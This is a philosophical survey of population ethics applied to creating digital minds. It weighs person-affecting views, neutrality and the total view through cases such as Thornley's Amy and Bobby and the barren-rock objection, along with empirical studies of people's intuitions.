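If we may still create Amy alone, we may give her a life at welfare level 1 when she could have had one at 10, even though the better option's only other effect would have been a good life for Bobby. A theory by Joe Horton similarly permits creating Amy alone at 1, and forbids creating both, when both could be at 49. Thornley illustrates this by supposing that Amy's two possible lives are identical except that the one at 1 ends with enough torture to cancel 48 points of welfare.

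If we may create both Amy and Bobby, we may lower Bobby's welfare by 90 points just to add a mediocre life for Amy. Podgorski's theory of complaints and answers permits an even more extreme trade, in which Amy is at 2 and Bobby is at 0, although Bobby alone could have been at 100. Even total utilitarianism, which critics accuse of sacrificing people to create more people, forbids that.

The remaining possibility is that we must create Bobby alone. Harm-minimisation implies this, since creating Bobby alone is the only option in the table that involves no harm. But a narrow view permits creating Amy alone when the only alternative is creating Bobby alone. Adding the option of creating both therefore makes it wrong to create Amy alone, even though creating both is itself wrong. Thornley calls this "Losers Can Dislodge Winners". Similarly, in an old story, the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser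 chose apple pie over blueberry, then switched to blueberry when he heard that there was also cherry.

The order in which options disappear would then matter too. Thornley shows this with a lever that jams partway, and a developer could produce the same effect by deleting a file. With all three designs ready to run, a narrow view forbids creating Amy alone and also forbids creating both. If the developer deletes the design for running both, only Amy alone and Bobby alone remain, and the view permits either.

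Some people with person-affecting intuitions accept this and think they can explain it. When the only alternative is to create Bobby alone, Amy has no complaint about her life at 1, because she could not have had a better one. When we could create both, she has a complaint, because she could have been at 10. The available options matter here because they determine what we could have done for the people we create, whereas the option of cherry pie gives Morgenbesser no reason to stop preferring apple.

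This is a real difference, but Amy's complaint is odd. To avoid it and still create her, we would have had to take 90 points from Bobby, which the view forbids, so she would be complaining that we didn't wrong Bobby for her benefit.

### Two launches instead of one

Wide views, which pair Amy with Bobby, require us to create Bobby even before a third option is added, so adding one need not change what we should do. Thornley argues against these views by spreading the choice over time.

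One case involves two levers. Pulling the left lever creates Amy with welfare 1, and leaving it alone creates nobody. Bobby will exist with welfare 100 unless we pull the right lever. If someone ties the levers together, we can either pull both and get Amy alone, or pull neither and get Bobby alone. A wide person-affecting view forbids pulling both.

Now someone cuts the rope, and we decide about the left lever before the right. Person-affecting views leave each decision, taken separately, up to us, because it only concerns whether to add a good life. But if we create Amy and then decline to create Bobby, we get the same result as the forbidden pull.

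With digital minds, the levers could be product launches. Suppose a company can launch a trillion minds at 80 in January and a different trillion at 90 in July. The two groups run on separate hardware, so neither launch affects the other or any human. If the company could choose only one group, a wide view would require the group at 90. Now suppose it launches the January group and then cancels the July one.

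A wide view could permit this, but it would then let a company do in two steps what it may not do in one. Thornley quotes Caspar Hare, who says of a similar case that such a difference is "too delicate a thing to support so much moral weight". In another of Thornley's examples, pulling a lever destroys the environment, so that 10 billion people have mediocre lives instead of a different 10 billion having wonderful ones. A wide view forbids pulling it. Thornley then splits the choice between two levers. The first replaces the wonderful future with one where the present generation painlessly agrees to be the last, and the second replaces that future with the mediocre one. Each step now seems permissible.

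Permitting the two steps would also undermine the main attraction of wide views. Parfit's original example was a parent who could have a child now or a happier child later. That parent faces two decisions, so a wide view of this kind would permit having the less happy child and then not having another.

A defender might answer that cutting the rope also lets us create both people or neither, and that perhaps those extra options make it permissible to create Amy alone. But we would have the same options if we had four buttons, for creating Amy alone, Bobby alone, both and neither. If the extra options make the difference, it would be permissible to press the button for Amy alone even when we could press the button for Bobby alone instead. Few people attracted to wide views would want to permit that.

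Alternatively, the January launch could be the mistake, because it allows the company to create only the worse-off group. A company whose designs kept improving would then have to wait until they stopped improving before launching anything. It would have to wait even if January's minds were at 89 and it could easily launch both groups.

The company could also be free to launch in January but, if it does, obliged to go through with the July launch. That gives up neutrality, because the company would then have a duty to create a trillion happy minds. If next year's design reaches 95, cancelling that launch would be wrong for the same reason, and a company whose designs improved every year would never be permitted to stop. Just as strangely, in the reverse case, a company that had once turned down a group at 90 would later do wrong by launching a group at 80, although every mind in it would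 have a good life and nobody would be worse off.

A more promising reply is to judge whole plans by what is still possible. Before January, the plan to launch the January group and cancel the July group is wrong, because the company could instead skip the January group and launch the July group. Once the January group exists, the company can no longer create the July group instead of it, so it may cancel the July launch. This means that a company that launches the January group in good faith and then changes its mind about the July group has done nothing wrong.

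However, a company that meant to cancel all along ends up in the same position. In July it is permitted to complete the plan that it was wrong to adopt in January. The wrong must lie in what the company intended or foresaw at the first launch. Thornley doubts that intentions affect what is permissible, as opposed to how much blame someone deserves. The company's intentions make no difference to the minds. A rule based on foresight would also reward companies for not looking ahead.

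Thornley concludes that we should reject person-affecting views and accept that, all else equal, we are sometimes required to create happy people. The thesis supports this with an example much like Pummer's button for creating happy people on distant planets. But Pummer has since defended the procreation asymmetry.

### Losing by small steps

Sequences of choices can also leave people worse off for no gain. Suppose the 10 billion humans are planning a population of digital minds and revise the plan three times before any of them exist. They follow a hard comparativist view that adds up welfare, and they judge each new plan only against the previous one.

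| Plan | Each human | Each of the trillion minds | Why the view requires the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | does not exist | |
| First revision | 80.01 | 80 | The humans gain, and the new good lives count for nothing |
| Second revision | 79.91 | 90 | The minds are in both plans and gain 10 trillion points, while the humans lose 1 billion |
| Third revision | 79.92 | does not exist | The humans gain, and the lost good lives count for nothing |

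The humans end up without digital minds, as they began, but each has lost 0.08 points and no one is better off. They could then go through the same changes again. Preferences that can be exploited like this are called a money pump, because someone could charge for each change.

Most of the families of views can avoid this pump. Presentists refuse the second revision because the minds do not exist yet. Necessitarians also refuse it, as long as the humans can still cancel the project. Someone minimising harm who foresees the second revision refuses the first, because it would leave each mind ten points below what it could have had. Actualists may refuse the third, since if the project goes ahead the minds will be actual and their good lives will count. The pump works against the simple idea that we should ignore anyone who exists in only one of the two plans being compared. Many people who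 agree with Narveson may have something close to this idea in mind, but there are other ways to develop his slogan.

Adelstein (2024), in *The Sequence Argument Against the Procreation Asymmetry*, describes two buttons offered in sequence. The first creates a happy person who will live for 70 years and gives a 70-year-old stranger an extra year of life. The second takes back the stranger's year and lets the new person live to 90. We seem to have most reason, though not necessarily a duty, to press each button when its turn comes. If so, Adelstein argues, we must also have most reason to press a single button with the same combined effect, which is just to create someone who lives happily to 90.

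We can arrange the test futures in the same way. The first button changes Humans Only by adding a trillion digital minds at 80 and raising every human from 80 to 81. The second returns every human to 80 and raises the digital minds to 90, which produces Digital Better. If both buttons are worth pressing, we have a reason to choose Digital Better over Humans Only, which neutrality denies.

One could block the argument by claiming that pressing the first button is incomparable with doing nothing, because neutrality is "greedy", meaning that adding a trillion minds could prevent a benefit of one point per human from making the outcome better overall. Adelstein replies that some benefit to existing people must be large enough to make the first button worth pressing, even if one point is not.

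A neutral range with an upper limit is compatible with that. If the range is 0 to 100, adding a trillion minds at 80 counts as a loss of 20 trillion points when measured against the top of the range. The humans would have to gain more than that, or over 2,000 points each, before the first button clearly improved things. The second button would then have to give the minds more than it took back from the humans. Each mind would gain more than 20 points and end up above 100, where adding it counts as good on this view.

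A view with no upper limit cannot avoid the problem this way. Its defenders would have to deny that any benefit to existing people could make the first button clearly worth pressing. Adelstein imagines a benefit that gives someone more welfare every second than everyone in history has had combined. It is hard to believe that also creating one happy person could make the button not worth pressing.

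Another way to block the argument is to look ahead. If we know that pressing the first button will lead us to press the second, we are choosing between Humans Only and Digital Better, and may choose either. Adelstein finds this irrational. He imagines a dialogue with someone who is about to create a child, which would also benefit a stranger. The person learns that the child could have something millions of times better if the stranger goes without the benefit. He agrees that the offer is good, but says that because of it he will no longer have the child. Looking ahead can also make us choose a smaller benefit. If one button gave an existing person 10 points but made the second button available, and another gave 8 points and did not, we would press the one that gave 8.

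This is less irrational than it looks. People sometimes decide against having a child because they know how much they would then owe it. They agree that a parent should make those sacrifices, so they do not want to become one. We would expect this if, as Frick argues, our reasons are conditional and creating someone subjects us to a standard that did not apply before. Adelstein is right that the agent's priorities must change once the new person is sure to exist, but a defender of neutrality thinks they should change.

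The economist Partha Dasgupta proposed a similar procedure. The first step is to rule out any option that is worse than another with exactly the same people in it. The second is to choose, from the remaining options, whichever is best for those who will exist in any case. In the example with the two buttons, we rule out the future with humans at 81 and minds at 80 because Digital Better has the same people and is better. That leaves Humans Only and Digital Better, which are equally good for the humans, so we may choose either. The drawback is more menu-dependence. If Digital Better were unavailable, we would have to choose the future with humans at 81, but when it is available, we may create nobody.

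However, the procedure does not solve the problem of Amy and Bobby. No two of the three options contain exactly the same people, so it rules out none of them, and nobody exists in all three. It therefore permits creating Amy alone at 1 or creating both at a loss of 90 points to Bobby. A wide version, which also compares options with different people but the same population size, rules out creating Amy alone but still permits creating both.

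A broader reply is that a person-affecting view need not rank every possible person's interests. Someone can decide to focus on people who exist or are sure to exist, and accept only minimal rules about creating others, such as not creating Amy at 1 when creating Bobby at 100 would be just as easy. A parent who waits fifteen years to have a happier child does something admirable, but one who doesn't wait may have good enough reasons. This approach doesn't require a complete ranking, but its defenders must still say which choices break the minimal rules. A company planning launches in January and July, for example, would still have to ask whether they are one choice or two.

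### When one person becomes two

Thornley's fission argument targets neutrality's dependence on who counts as a new person. Thornley returns to Anna, who can live out a life at 80 or divide into two people, Lefty and Righty. If both count as extra people, a hard view forbids a division that seems good for her. Thornley quotes Parfit's question, "How could a double success be a failure?" If only Lefty survived and had a wonderful life, that would plainly be good for Anna, and it is hard to see how Righty also doing well could change that.

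We also can't count just one of them as extra, since they might be exactly alike. A natural compromise is to give each half weight, and Thornley tests it with these options.

| Option | Anna before dividing | Lefty | Righty | Total with half weight for Lefty and Righty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No division | 80 | does not exist | does not exist | 80 |
| Unequal division | 10 | 90 | 10 | 60 |
| Equal division | 10 | 60 | 60 | 70 |

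With half weights, a hard view requires us to leave Anna undivided. But the unequal division seems better for her than no division. With Lefty alone, she would have 10 points followed by 90, and she would have no reason to bribe the surgeon to destroy the half of her brain that would become Righty. The equal division seems better for her still, because Righty gains 50 points and Lefty loses only 30. So the view forbids something that is better for the only person who already exists and good for everyone else, which hardly seems person-affecting.

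The last possibility is that neither Lefty nor Righty is extra, so their welfare counts in full. Person-affecting views then face their own version of the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose we could divide each of 10 billion people at the start of life into 81 people with welfare 1, instead of letting each have a life with welfare 80. Total welfare would rise from 800 billion to 810 billion, so a view that adds up welfare and requires the best outcome would require us to divide them. Almost everyone would have expected a person-affecting view to forbid replacing wonderful lives with far more barely good ones.

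The same goes for gambles on the distant future. If people reproduced by dividing, like amoebae, and the future could hold 100 quadrillion wonderful stretches of life, the 8 billion people alive now might have to give up nearly everything good in their lives for a tiny chance of securing that future. The chance is 8 billion divided by 100 quadrillion, or about eight in a hundred million, which is a tenth of the figure Thornley gives.

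Defenders can say that these results are less troubling than the originals, because each original person benefits from having many successors. Thornley finds this unconvincing when the choice is between dividing a happy person and relieving someone else's suffering. Defenders can also stop adding up welfare, or deny that we must always do what is best. But supporters of the total view can make the same changes and avoid the same problems, so person-affecting views gain no advantage.

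None of this shows that creating an entirely new mind is good. Some people accept neutrality because they think an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody. They can consistently say that dividing is better for Anna, while creating a stranger is better for no one. But they can no longer easily claim that neutrality protects us from having to create enormous populations of mediocre lives.

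Because software is easy to copy, it matters in practice which minds count as extra. Suppose a company could reach a trillion minds, each with a welfare level of 80, either by copying one existing mind or by building every mind from scratch. If copies do not count as extra, a view that adds up welfare may require the company to make the copies but be neutral about building minds from scratch, even though the lives would be equally good.

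A developer could also start each new mind with only some of the original's memories and character. Thornley draws on a series of cases from Parfit in which these connections weaken a little at a time. If a mind either counts as the original's successor or does not, then somewhere in the series, removing one faint memory turns a life we must create into one we have no reason to create. Letting the mind's weight fall gradually would avoid that jump, but partial weights led a hard view to forbid the division that was better for Anna.

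## How the total view and its rivals rank futures full of thriving digital minds

The cases of Amy, Bobby and Anna raise problems for person-affecting views in particular choices. A broader objection is that neutrality gets the value of the whole future wrong. Humans Only contains no one but the people alive now, so taken literally, it leaves a lifeless planet once the last of them dies. Digital Added could be the same except that a trillion good lives follow. If creating the minds is neutral, does it matter which future we get?

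Whether Digital Added, the future full of thriving digital minds, is better than a lifeless planet depends on the kind of neutrality. If new good lives leave the world exactly as good as it was, the two futures are equally good. If the two futures are incomparable, Digital Added is still not better, though someone may reasonably prefer it. If neutrality means only that there is no duty to create the minds, their lives can have all the value that the total view gives them.

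### Utopia and the barren rock

Gloor's *Population ethics without axiology* quotes a challenge from Utilitarianism.net, a website that explains and defends utilitarianism: how could a universe of flourishing lives "not be better than a barren rock"? According to the passage, a view that denies this is arguably too nihilistic to take seriously. The comparison is between futures considered in advance, when someone who is neutral about creating the flourishing people cannot say that their universe would be better than the rock. Once those people exist, nearly every view gives weight to their welfare.

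Critics also object that if new lives have no value, a good enough party for the people already alive would more than make up for the absence of everyone who might have come later. Suppose the party raises every human's welfare from 80 to 81, and nobody ever builds a digital mind. The party adds 10 billion points of welfare, while the missing lives would have contained 80 trillion. Readers who don't find this so terrible may be picturing themselves as guests at the party. They can instead imagine that Cleopatra's generation held it, and that we are among the people who never came to exist.

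A defender of neutrality can reply that the Cleopatra example is a little misleading. We already exist, so when we imagine her preventing our lives, it feels as if she is taking them away from us. A person can also be glad to be alive without thinking it important to create others like them, just as an introvert can be glad to be one without wanting more introverts. This reply explains some of the example's force, but it doesn't answer the rock comparison, which doesn't involve imagining our own absence.

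The charge becomes more serious if failing to create super-beneficiaries would be an existential catastrophe, a view that Shulman and Bostrom report without endorsing. That view can favour extreme gambles even when the digital minds are no better off than humans. If we rank gambles by expected total welfare, a 1% chance of Digital Added is better than a certainty of Humans Only, even with a 99% chance of a future where every life, including ours, is worth nothing. The gamble's expected total is 808 billion points, against 800 billion for Humans Only. Anyone who calls the loss of the digital minds a catastrophe on totalist grounds has to accept such comparisons or explain why risk changes the ranking.

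Unless neutrality is greedy, it can even rank utopia below the rock, because any large population would include a few bad lives and the good ones would add no value. Pettersson (2013) argues in *The intuition of neutrality and consequentialist thinking* that, for choices of social policy, it is hard to interpret neutrality without creating reasons to favour an empty future.

Bramble (2023), in *The Heart of the Problem with Longtermism*, argues against the idea that each new happy being in itself adds value to the world, an idea Bramble thinks lies behind much of the concern with the very distant future. People who hold it often appeal to Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war. They also cite Larry Temkin's example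 of a pill that would give everyone 120 wonderful years instead of 80 but end humanity. Temkin thinks taking it would be terrible, even if it were better for everyone who took it.

Bramble imagines a different extinction. In the distant future, people live lives as good as lives can be, and there is nothing left for them to discover or accomplish. They unanimously decide to have no children, so that humanity ends while life is at its best. Bramble finds nothing to regret in this, although it prevents as many happy lives as the other extinctions do. The lost lives therefore can't be what makes those extinctions bad. Apart from the harm to the people who die, Bramble thinks those extinctions are extremely sad but not bad, and that we mistake the sadness for badness. For example, it is deeply sad when an old woman dies with no living friends or relatives and someone throws away her treasured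 possessions, but throwing them away doesn't make the world worse.

This is a real alternative explanation, but the possessions are not a close analogy. Seeing them thrown away is sad because they mattered to someone. If a population of digital minds never exists, nothing that mattered to any of them is lost, so the sadness must be about something else. One obvious candidate is the lives that nobody will live. The case of the contented utopians also favors Bramble, because their projects are complete and everyone consents.

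In Bramble's other case, which is close to the choice between Humans Only and Digital Added, waving a wand would create trillions of happy beings in a part of the universe that nobody here could ever visit or contact. Bramble thinks you do nothing bad if you put the wand down and get on with your life. Pummer imagines a very similar case, a button that creates happy people on distant planets, and initially thought it wrong not to press it. Even if Bramble is right, the wand case mainly supports the claim that we have no duty to create the happy beings, and the universe could still be much better with them in it.

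The three charges therefore succeed against different versions of neutrality.

| Charge | New lives leave the world equally good | The futures are incomparable | There is no duty to create the lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utopia is no better than a barren rock | Succeeds | Succeeds if the lives fall within the neutral range | Fails |
| Losing utopia would not be a catastrophe | Succeeds | Succeeds, though people may reasonably regret the loss | Fails |
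| A party for existing people would more than make up for the loss | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds only against hard views, which require us to hold the party |

The party charge fails against incomparability because of greediness. If the neutral range runs from 0 to 100, replacing the party with Digital Added changes the value of the future by +79.99 trillion at the bottom of the range and −20.01 trillion at the top. Neither future is therefore better, so the party doesn't make up for the missing lives, nor do the lives make up for the missing party.

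### Bigger, duller futures

The total view has no trouble with the rock, but it ranks other futures strangely. Digital Better contains 90.8 trillion points of welfare. A future with no humans and 91 trillion digital minds, each at a welfare level of 1, contains 91 trillion points. The total view therefore ranks this second future higher, although every life in it is barely worth living, which is a digital version of the Repugnant Conclusion.

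Totalists don't necessarily have to build as many minds as they can. *Population Ethics*, a chapter on Utilitarianism.net, points out that a larger population doesn't guarantee more welfare in practice. With fixed hardware, totalists would want the design that produces the most welfare per chip. If a mind at welfare level 1 needs more than a ninetieth of the hardware of a mind at level 90, building the thriving minds produces more total welfare.

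It is unclear which design of mind would be the most efficient at producing welfare. Shulman and Bostrom consider how welfare might change with the size of a mind. If welfare grows more slowly than the resources a mind needs, the most efficient population is a huge number of tiny minds, and insects may already have a greater combined capacity for welfare than humans. If it grows faster, it is best to put all the resources into a few giant minds. Human-sized minds would be the most efficient only if something special happened near our own scale, which they think would be a suspicious coincidence. So a totalist might favour minds with less welfare than ours or far more, depending on engineering facts that nobody knows yet.

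Neutrality doesn't rank Digital Better above the 91 trillion dull minds either, though most people want that ranking. On the 0-to-100 range, the two futures are incomparable, because the dull future has slightly more value at the bottom of the range and Digital Better has vastly more at the top. So someone who becomes neutral to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion can deny that the dull future is better, but can't say that it is worse. They can also no longer say that Digital Better is better than an empty universe.

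With a range from 10 to 60, creating minds at 90 would improve the world, and creating minds at 1 would make it worse. The drawback is that creating someone with a barely good life would make the world worse, which Rabinowicz wanted to avoid by starting the range at zero.

Variable-value views hold that adding good lives matters a great deal when there are few people, and that average welfare matters more as the population grows. These views can rank Digital Better above both the empty universe and the 91 trillion dull minds. But once there are enough super-beneficiaries, another human with an excellent life would lower the average, and such a view could count adding that human as bad even if supporting them required no resources.

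The same conflict between quantity and quality comes up within a single life. Hardly anyone is neutral about extra good years of life. Such neutrality would mean that an early death is no loss to the person who dies. But if we judge a life by adding up its good moments, a long enough series of barely pleasant ones is better than a century in utopia. Suppose the century is worth 80 points and the dull life is worth a millionth of a point per year. The dull life is worth more after 80 million years, which a digital mind running a million times faster than a human would experience in 80 calendar years. Thornley notes that person-affecting views are as vulnerable to this result as their rivals, since it depends only on how we add up welfare within a life.

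An unpleasant implication here is not a decisive objection to any one theory. In *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, Budolfson and Spears (2022) point to formal proofs that nobody can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion without giving up some other premise. We have to ask which premise is easiest to give up, and many people would give up most other premises before the idea that utopia is better than a rock.

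### Sacrifices for a small chance

The total view can also require great sacrifices from people who already exist. In Thornley's Repugnant Transition, everyone on Earth accepts a life barely worth living to create many extra people whose lives are no better. If the 10 billion humans in the test futures each went from 80 to 1, they would lose 790 billion points in total. Creating 800 billion digital minds at 1, fewer minds than Digital Added contains, would more than make up for this loss, so total utilitarianism would require the trade.

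The gain need not even be likely. In another of Thornley's cases, Earth could support 10 billion people per century for a billion years, which is ten million centuries:

10¹⁰ × 10⁷ = 10¹⁷ wonderful lives

Otherwise, a disaster will end humanity in about a century. The 8 billion people alive now also expect wonderful lives, but by making their own lives barely worth living they can raise the chance of the long future by *p*. This costs about as much as removing 8 billion wonderful lives, and the expected gain is *p* × 10¹⁷ such lives. On expected total utilitarianism, they must make the sacrifice if

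*p* ≥ (8 × 10⁹) / 10¹⁷ = 8 × 10⁻⁸

That is about eight in a hundred million, the same chance as in the case where people reproduce by dividing.

Digital minds could fill the long future instead. If 10¹⁷ of them would live at welfare level 80, the total view would require lowering the 10 billion humans from 80 to 1 for about a one-in-ten-million chance of that future. If only the trillion minds in Digital Added were at stake, the chance would have to be about 1% to justify the same loss.

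Person-affecting views mostly avoid this requirement, unless the future minds are copies that count as continuations of us. Thornley notes that totalists can avoid it too, by denying that we must always do what is best. They would still think the gamble is better than a safe, happy life for everyone alive, but not that anyone must take it. The same distinction between what is best and what we must do protects neutrality from the barren-rock charge.

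Someone who also rejects the ranking has to evaluate risk differently, and Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that this too has a drawback. To avoid chasing tiny chances of enormous gains, we must either be willing to pass up arbitrarily large gains to prevent a tiny increase in risk, or deny that "better than" is transitive. Non-utilitarians face this problem too, because any theory that gives some weight to helping people needs an account of risk.

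### Giving everything to the minds

Shulman and Bostrom say that if super-beneficiaries already existed, simple utilitarianism, assuming everyone complied with it, would have us transfer all our resources to them and let humanity perish once we were no longer useful. Critics have long treated Nozick's utility monster as a reason to reject utilitarianism, but nearly every theory that judges outcomes by welfare alone may lead to the same conclusion.

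The argument's premise is that the resources needed to support one happy human could instead support ten digital minds, each with 100 times the human's welfare. If replacing one human with ten such minds is an improvement, so is replacing the next, and so on until no humans are left. By transitivity, the future with only digital minds is better than any mixture of humans and digital minds.

Total welfare rises at every step, and so does the average. Prioritarians, who give more weight to welfare that goes to the worse off, get the same result. If each life counts for the square root of its welfare, a human at 80 counts for about 8.9, while ten digital minds at 8,000 count for about 894. The digital minds have 1,000 times as much welfare as the human but count for only 100 times as much, which still ranks them far higher. Even if we ignored all welfare above 80, there would be ten lives at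 the maximum instead of one.

Person-affecting views give us reason to protect the humans who already exist. For future generations, the strong versions that rely on the person-affecting restriction imply that the mixed and all-digital futures are incomparable, because different people live in each. Replacing future humans would then be neither better nor worse, so these versions don't support a preference for having humans in the distant future.

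A proposed alternative, called group prioritarianism, gives priority to worse-off groups as well as or instead of worse-off individuals. It adds up welfare within each group, applies a function *g* that rises more and more slowly, and then adds the results:

value = *g*(total welfare of digital minds) + *g*(total welfare of humans)

If *g* is the square root and digital minds turn resources into welfare 1,000 times as efficiently as humans, the best division gives the minds about 99.9% of resources and humans about 0.1%. At 10,000 times the efficiency, humans get about 0.01%, the same share as in a compromise that Shulman and Bostrom suggest. If *g* is a logarithm, each group gets half, however efficient the minds are. The view rules out complete replacement, but we can't use it to work out humans' share until we choose *g*.

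The result also depends on who counts as a group. If everyone is a group of one, the view becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if humans and digital minds form a single group, nothing protects the humans. Group membership can also override how well individuals are doing, which makes it hard to see the view as giving priority to the worse off. With the square root, if there are 90 trillion digital minds at welfare level 1 and 10 billion humans at level 80, an extra point for a human counts more than ten times as much as one for a digital mind, even though the human is better off.

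New groups pose a further problem. Splitting one group with 1,000 points into two groups with 500 each would raise the total value from about 31.6 to 44.7 without improving anyone's life. To prevent this, the proposal treats futures with different groups as incomparable. In effect, it favours making existing groups happier but, like Narveson's view, is neutral about creating happy new ones. The first digital minds would be a new group, so Humans Only and Digital Added are again incomparable. Group prioritarianism protects humanity's interests against those of digital minds that already exist, but its neutrality about creating such minds leaves it open to the barren-rock charge too.

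### How much depends on getting it right

*No Easy Eutopia*, an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), argues that a future that seems wonderful could still miss most of the value that was possible. One reason it gives is that theories of population ethics favour opposite futures. With fixed resources, the total view might favour a vast number of beings with comparatively low welfare, in which case a small population with excellent lives would miss almost all the value. Views that set a positive critical level, or give weight to average welfare, might favour the small population.

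Suppose the same hardware could support either a trillion minds with welfare of 90 each or 100 trillion minds with welfare of 20 each. On the total view, which adds up everyone's welfare, the smaller population is worth 90 trillion points and the larger is worth 2,000 trillion. On a critical-level view that subtracts 30 points for each life, the smaller is worth 60 trillion and the larger is worth minus 1,000 trillion. Developers who follow the total view could therefore create a population that is much worse than nothing on the critical-level view. If they create the smaller population instead and the total view is right, they lose 95.5% of the value they could have created.

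Short lives raise the same issue. Future society might run digital minds for one task and then shut them down. A critical-level view could count a future full of happy but very short lives as bad overall, because each life would contain too little welfare to reach the critical level. The total view would count the same lives as a gain, though longer ones might use the hardware better.

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "fussy" if it counts only a narrow range of futures as close to the best. The total view is very fussy about scale. Our descendants could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so a thriving civilization that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the potential value, assuming nobody else would use the other galaxies well.

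This gives the total view a version of the barren-rock problem. If 10¹⁷ minds at 80 are possible, Digital Better has only about a hundred-thousandth of the possible total welfare. Maximising expected total welfare would then mean giving up a guaranteed Digital Better for a 0.002% chance of the larger future, with extinction otherwise. The total view ranks utopia above the rock, but it can imply that a smaller utopia is hardly worth keeping when a larger one is possible.

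Capping the value that good lives can add would avoid many of these gambles, but Moorhouse and MacAskill find that such views usually have other problems. A version they consider perhaps the least implausible limits how much good things can count but not how much bad things can. Suppose the limit is 1,000 trillion points. Digital with Misery contains 50 million points of misery, and one in a million of its minds is wretched. If its population grew to more than 20 million times its size with the same proportion of wretched minds, the misery would exceed the limit, and the future would be worse than an empty one.

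Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that we can always rank two futures or call them equal, which they acknowledge is a substantial assumption. If futures can be incomparable, many may have no place on a single scale, and it may be meaningless to ask what percentage of the best future's value they achieve. Their argument therefore shows how much the choice matters between theories that rank every future, but a defender of neutrality can still deny that such a scale exists.

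### Does ethics need to rank every population?

Gloor goes further and questions whether there is an objective theory of value that could rank all populations. On Gloor's account, things are valuable because they serve someone's interests or goals. This gives fairly clear guidance when we know who will exist. But when our choice determines how many people there will be and what they will want, "serve people's interests" is too vague to settle what we should do.

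Gloor compares this with being athletic. A sprinter and a marathon runner are fit in different ways, and there is no further fact about which is fitter. In the same way, people who want to devote themselves to doing good can reasonably disagree about what that means. Some will focus on those who exist or are sure to exist. Others will try to create happy people, or to prevent lives that might go badly. Gloor calls these different forms of "ambitious morality". Everyone is also bound by a "minimal morality", roughly a requirement not to be a jerk.

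Gloor works out what minimal morality requires of creators by imagining a court where possible people can address them. Some can make complaints, which any fair-minded creator must take seriously. Others can only make appeals, which are requests to someone who already wants to help them. A happy mind that nobody creates can make an appeal but not a complaint. The million wretched minds in Digital with Misery could complain that their makers created beings who would regret existing. The minds in Digital Added could also complain if it would have been just as easy to give them the lives in Digital Better. Gloor adds that creating minds destined for constant misery would be wrong even if developers designed them to prefer existing.

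The framework also separates two versions of the Repugnant Conclusion. In the first, an existing paradise is turned into a larger, duller population, which minimal morality forbids unless enough of the inhabitants agree. In the second version, we choose which new population to start in a distant galaxy. Ambitious moralities differ on which to choose, and Gloor doesn't expect an argument to show that only one answer is defensible.

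This is a good reply to the charge that person-affecting views rank utopia wrongly. Someone can concentrate on existing people without claiming that a rock is as good as utopia. They have chosen a different project from the totalist's. But the reply supports neutrality only as one reasonable option, and totalists can just as reasonably make creating happy digital minds their life's work.

The barren rock also remains a problem for people who don't believe in objective value. We can ask whether the happiness of the people in one future gives a kind person reason to prefer it to the other. Someone who shares Gloor's outlook may reply that "preferable" is as mysterious as "good" if it is supposed to be the same for everyone. But each of us still has to decide which future we prefer, and most people who imagine both won't be indifferent. Gloor also admits that the scope of minimal morality is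 unclear and that the framework has no satisfying solution to the non-identity problem, which matters a great deal for developers choosing between designs.

### What people say when researchers ask them

Philosophers on both sides, including Broome and Frick, assume that many people share intuitions like neutrality. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues tested such assumptions in *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), which reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants. They asked people to evaluate populations with different numbers of happy and unhappy members, focusing on which states of the world are better rather than what anyone should do.

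In the two experiments about adding new people, participants judged it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones. This counts against neutrality as a claim about goodness, but not as a claim about duty, because someone can think that a happy child makes the world better without thinking that anyone has to have one.

The participants were not consistent totalists either. In other experiments, they believed that a population needs more happy than unhappy people to be good overall. They preferred both higher total welfare and higher average welfare. Some of their judgments were hard to defend on any theory. For example, they thought it better to add suffering people to a miserable world if the newcomers suffered a little less than everyone else, since this raised the average. When the researchers prompted them to reflect, their preference for higher total welfare became stronger.

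Caviola and colleagues also describe earlier work by Dean Spears. In the experiment that Aaron cites, participants considered a couple deciding whether to have another child. Only 15% thought that the prospect of a miserable life was relevant to the decision but the prospect of a happy one was not. But in a different study, Spears asked people to rank populations and allowed ties. Fewer than half (46%) ranked a larger population with excellent lives above a smaller one with equally excellent lives, which is close to the choice between Digital Added and Humans Only.

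People seem to become more cautious when some of the new lives would be bad. In *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, the Center for Reducing Suffering cites a finding by Caviola and colleagues that people, on average, wanted roughly 100 happy people for each unhappy one before they would press a button to create a new world. Digital with Misery has a million thriving minds for each wretched one, which far exceeds that ratio.

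Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman found a much stricter attitude in a pilot study, which Caviola and colleagues summarize. All 14 participants refused to press a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and ten others a minute of similarly intense pleasure. All but one said that no number of people receiving pleasure would change their mind. The sample was tiny. Participants were also asked what they would do themselves, and people may refuse to cause pain even when they think the result would be better.

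The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, asked two experts to assess the work of Caviola and colleagues. Reinstein, in *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022 population ethical*, calls the work a strong start that needs follow-up before we can be reasonably confident about what people in general think. Stijn Bruers, one of the evaluators, had only weak confidence in the finding that people reject neutrality and the asymmetry. He expects the answers to depend on which populations people can choose between, and suspects that more people would accept the asymmetry when it helps them avoid a repugnant conclusion, especially after reflection. If so, the public would resemble philosophers, who often turn to neutrality only after seeing what the total view implies.

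## Reasons to want such a future that do not rest on the new minds' welfare

Someone who accepts neutrality can still want a future with thriving digital minds for the sake of humanity as a whole, or for what the minds would do for us, and can oppose it on the same grounds. Neutrality rules out only one reason for wanting such a future, which is that the new lives would be good for the minds that live them.

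### Keeping humanity going

Frick thinks we should try to prevent human extinction because humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, and not because we should maximise the number of happy lives. He has in mind capacities such as language, rational thought, moral understanding, and the ability to make and appreciate art and science. When we value something for its own sake, we usually have reason to preserve it, as with an old language or an endangered species.

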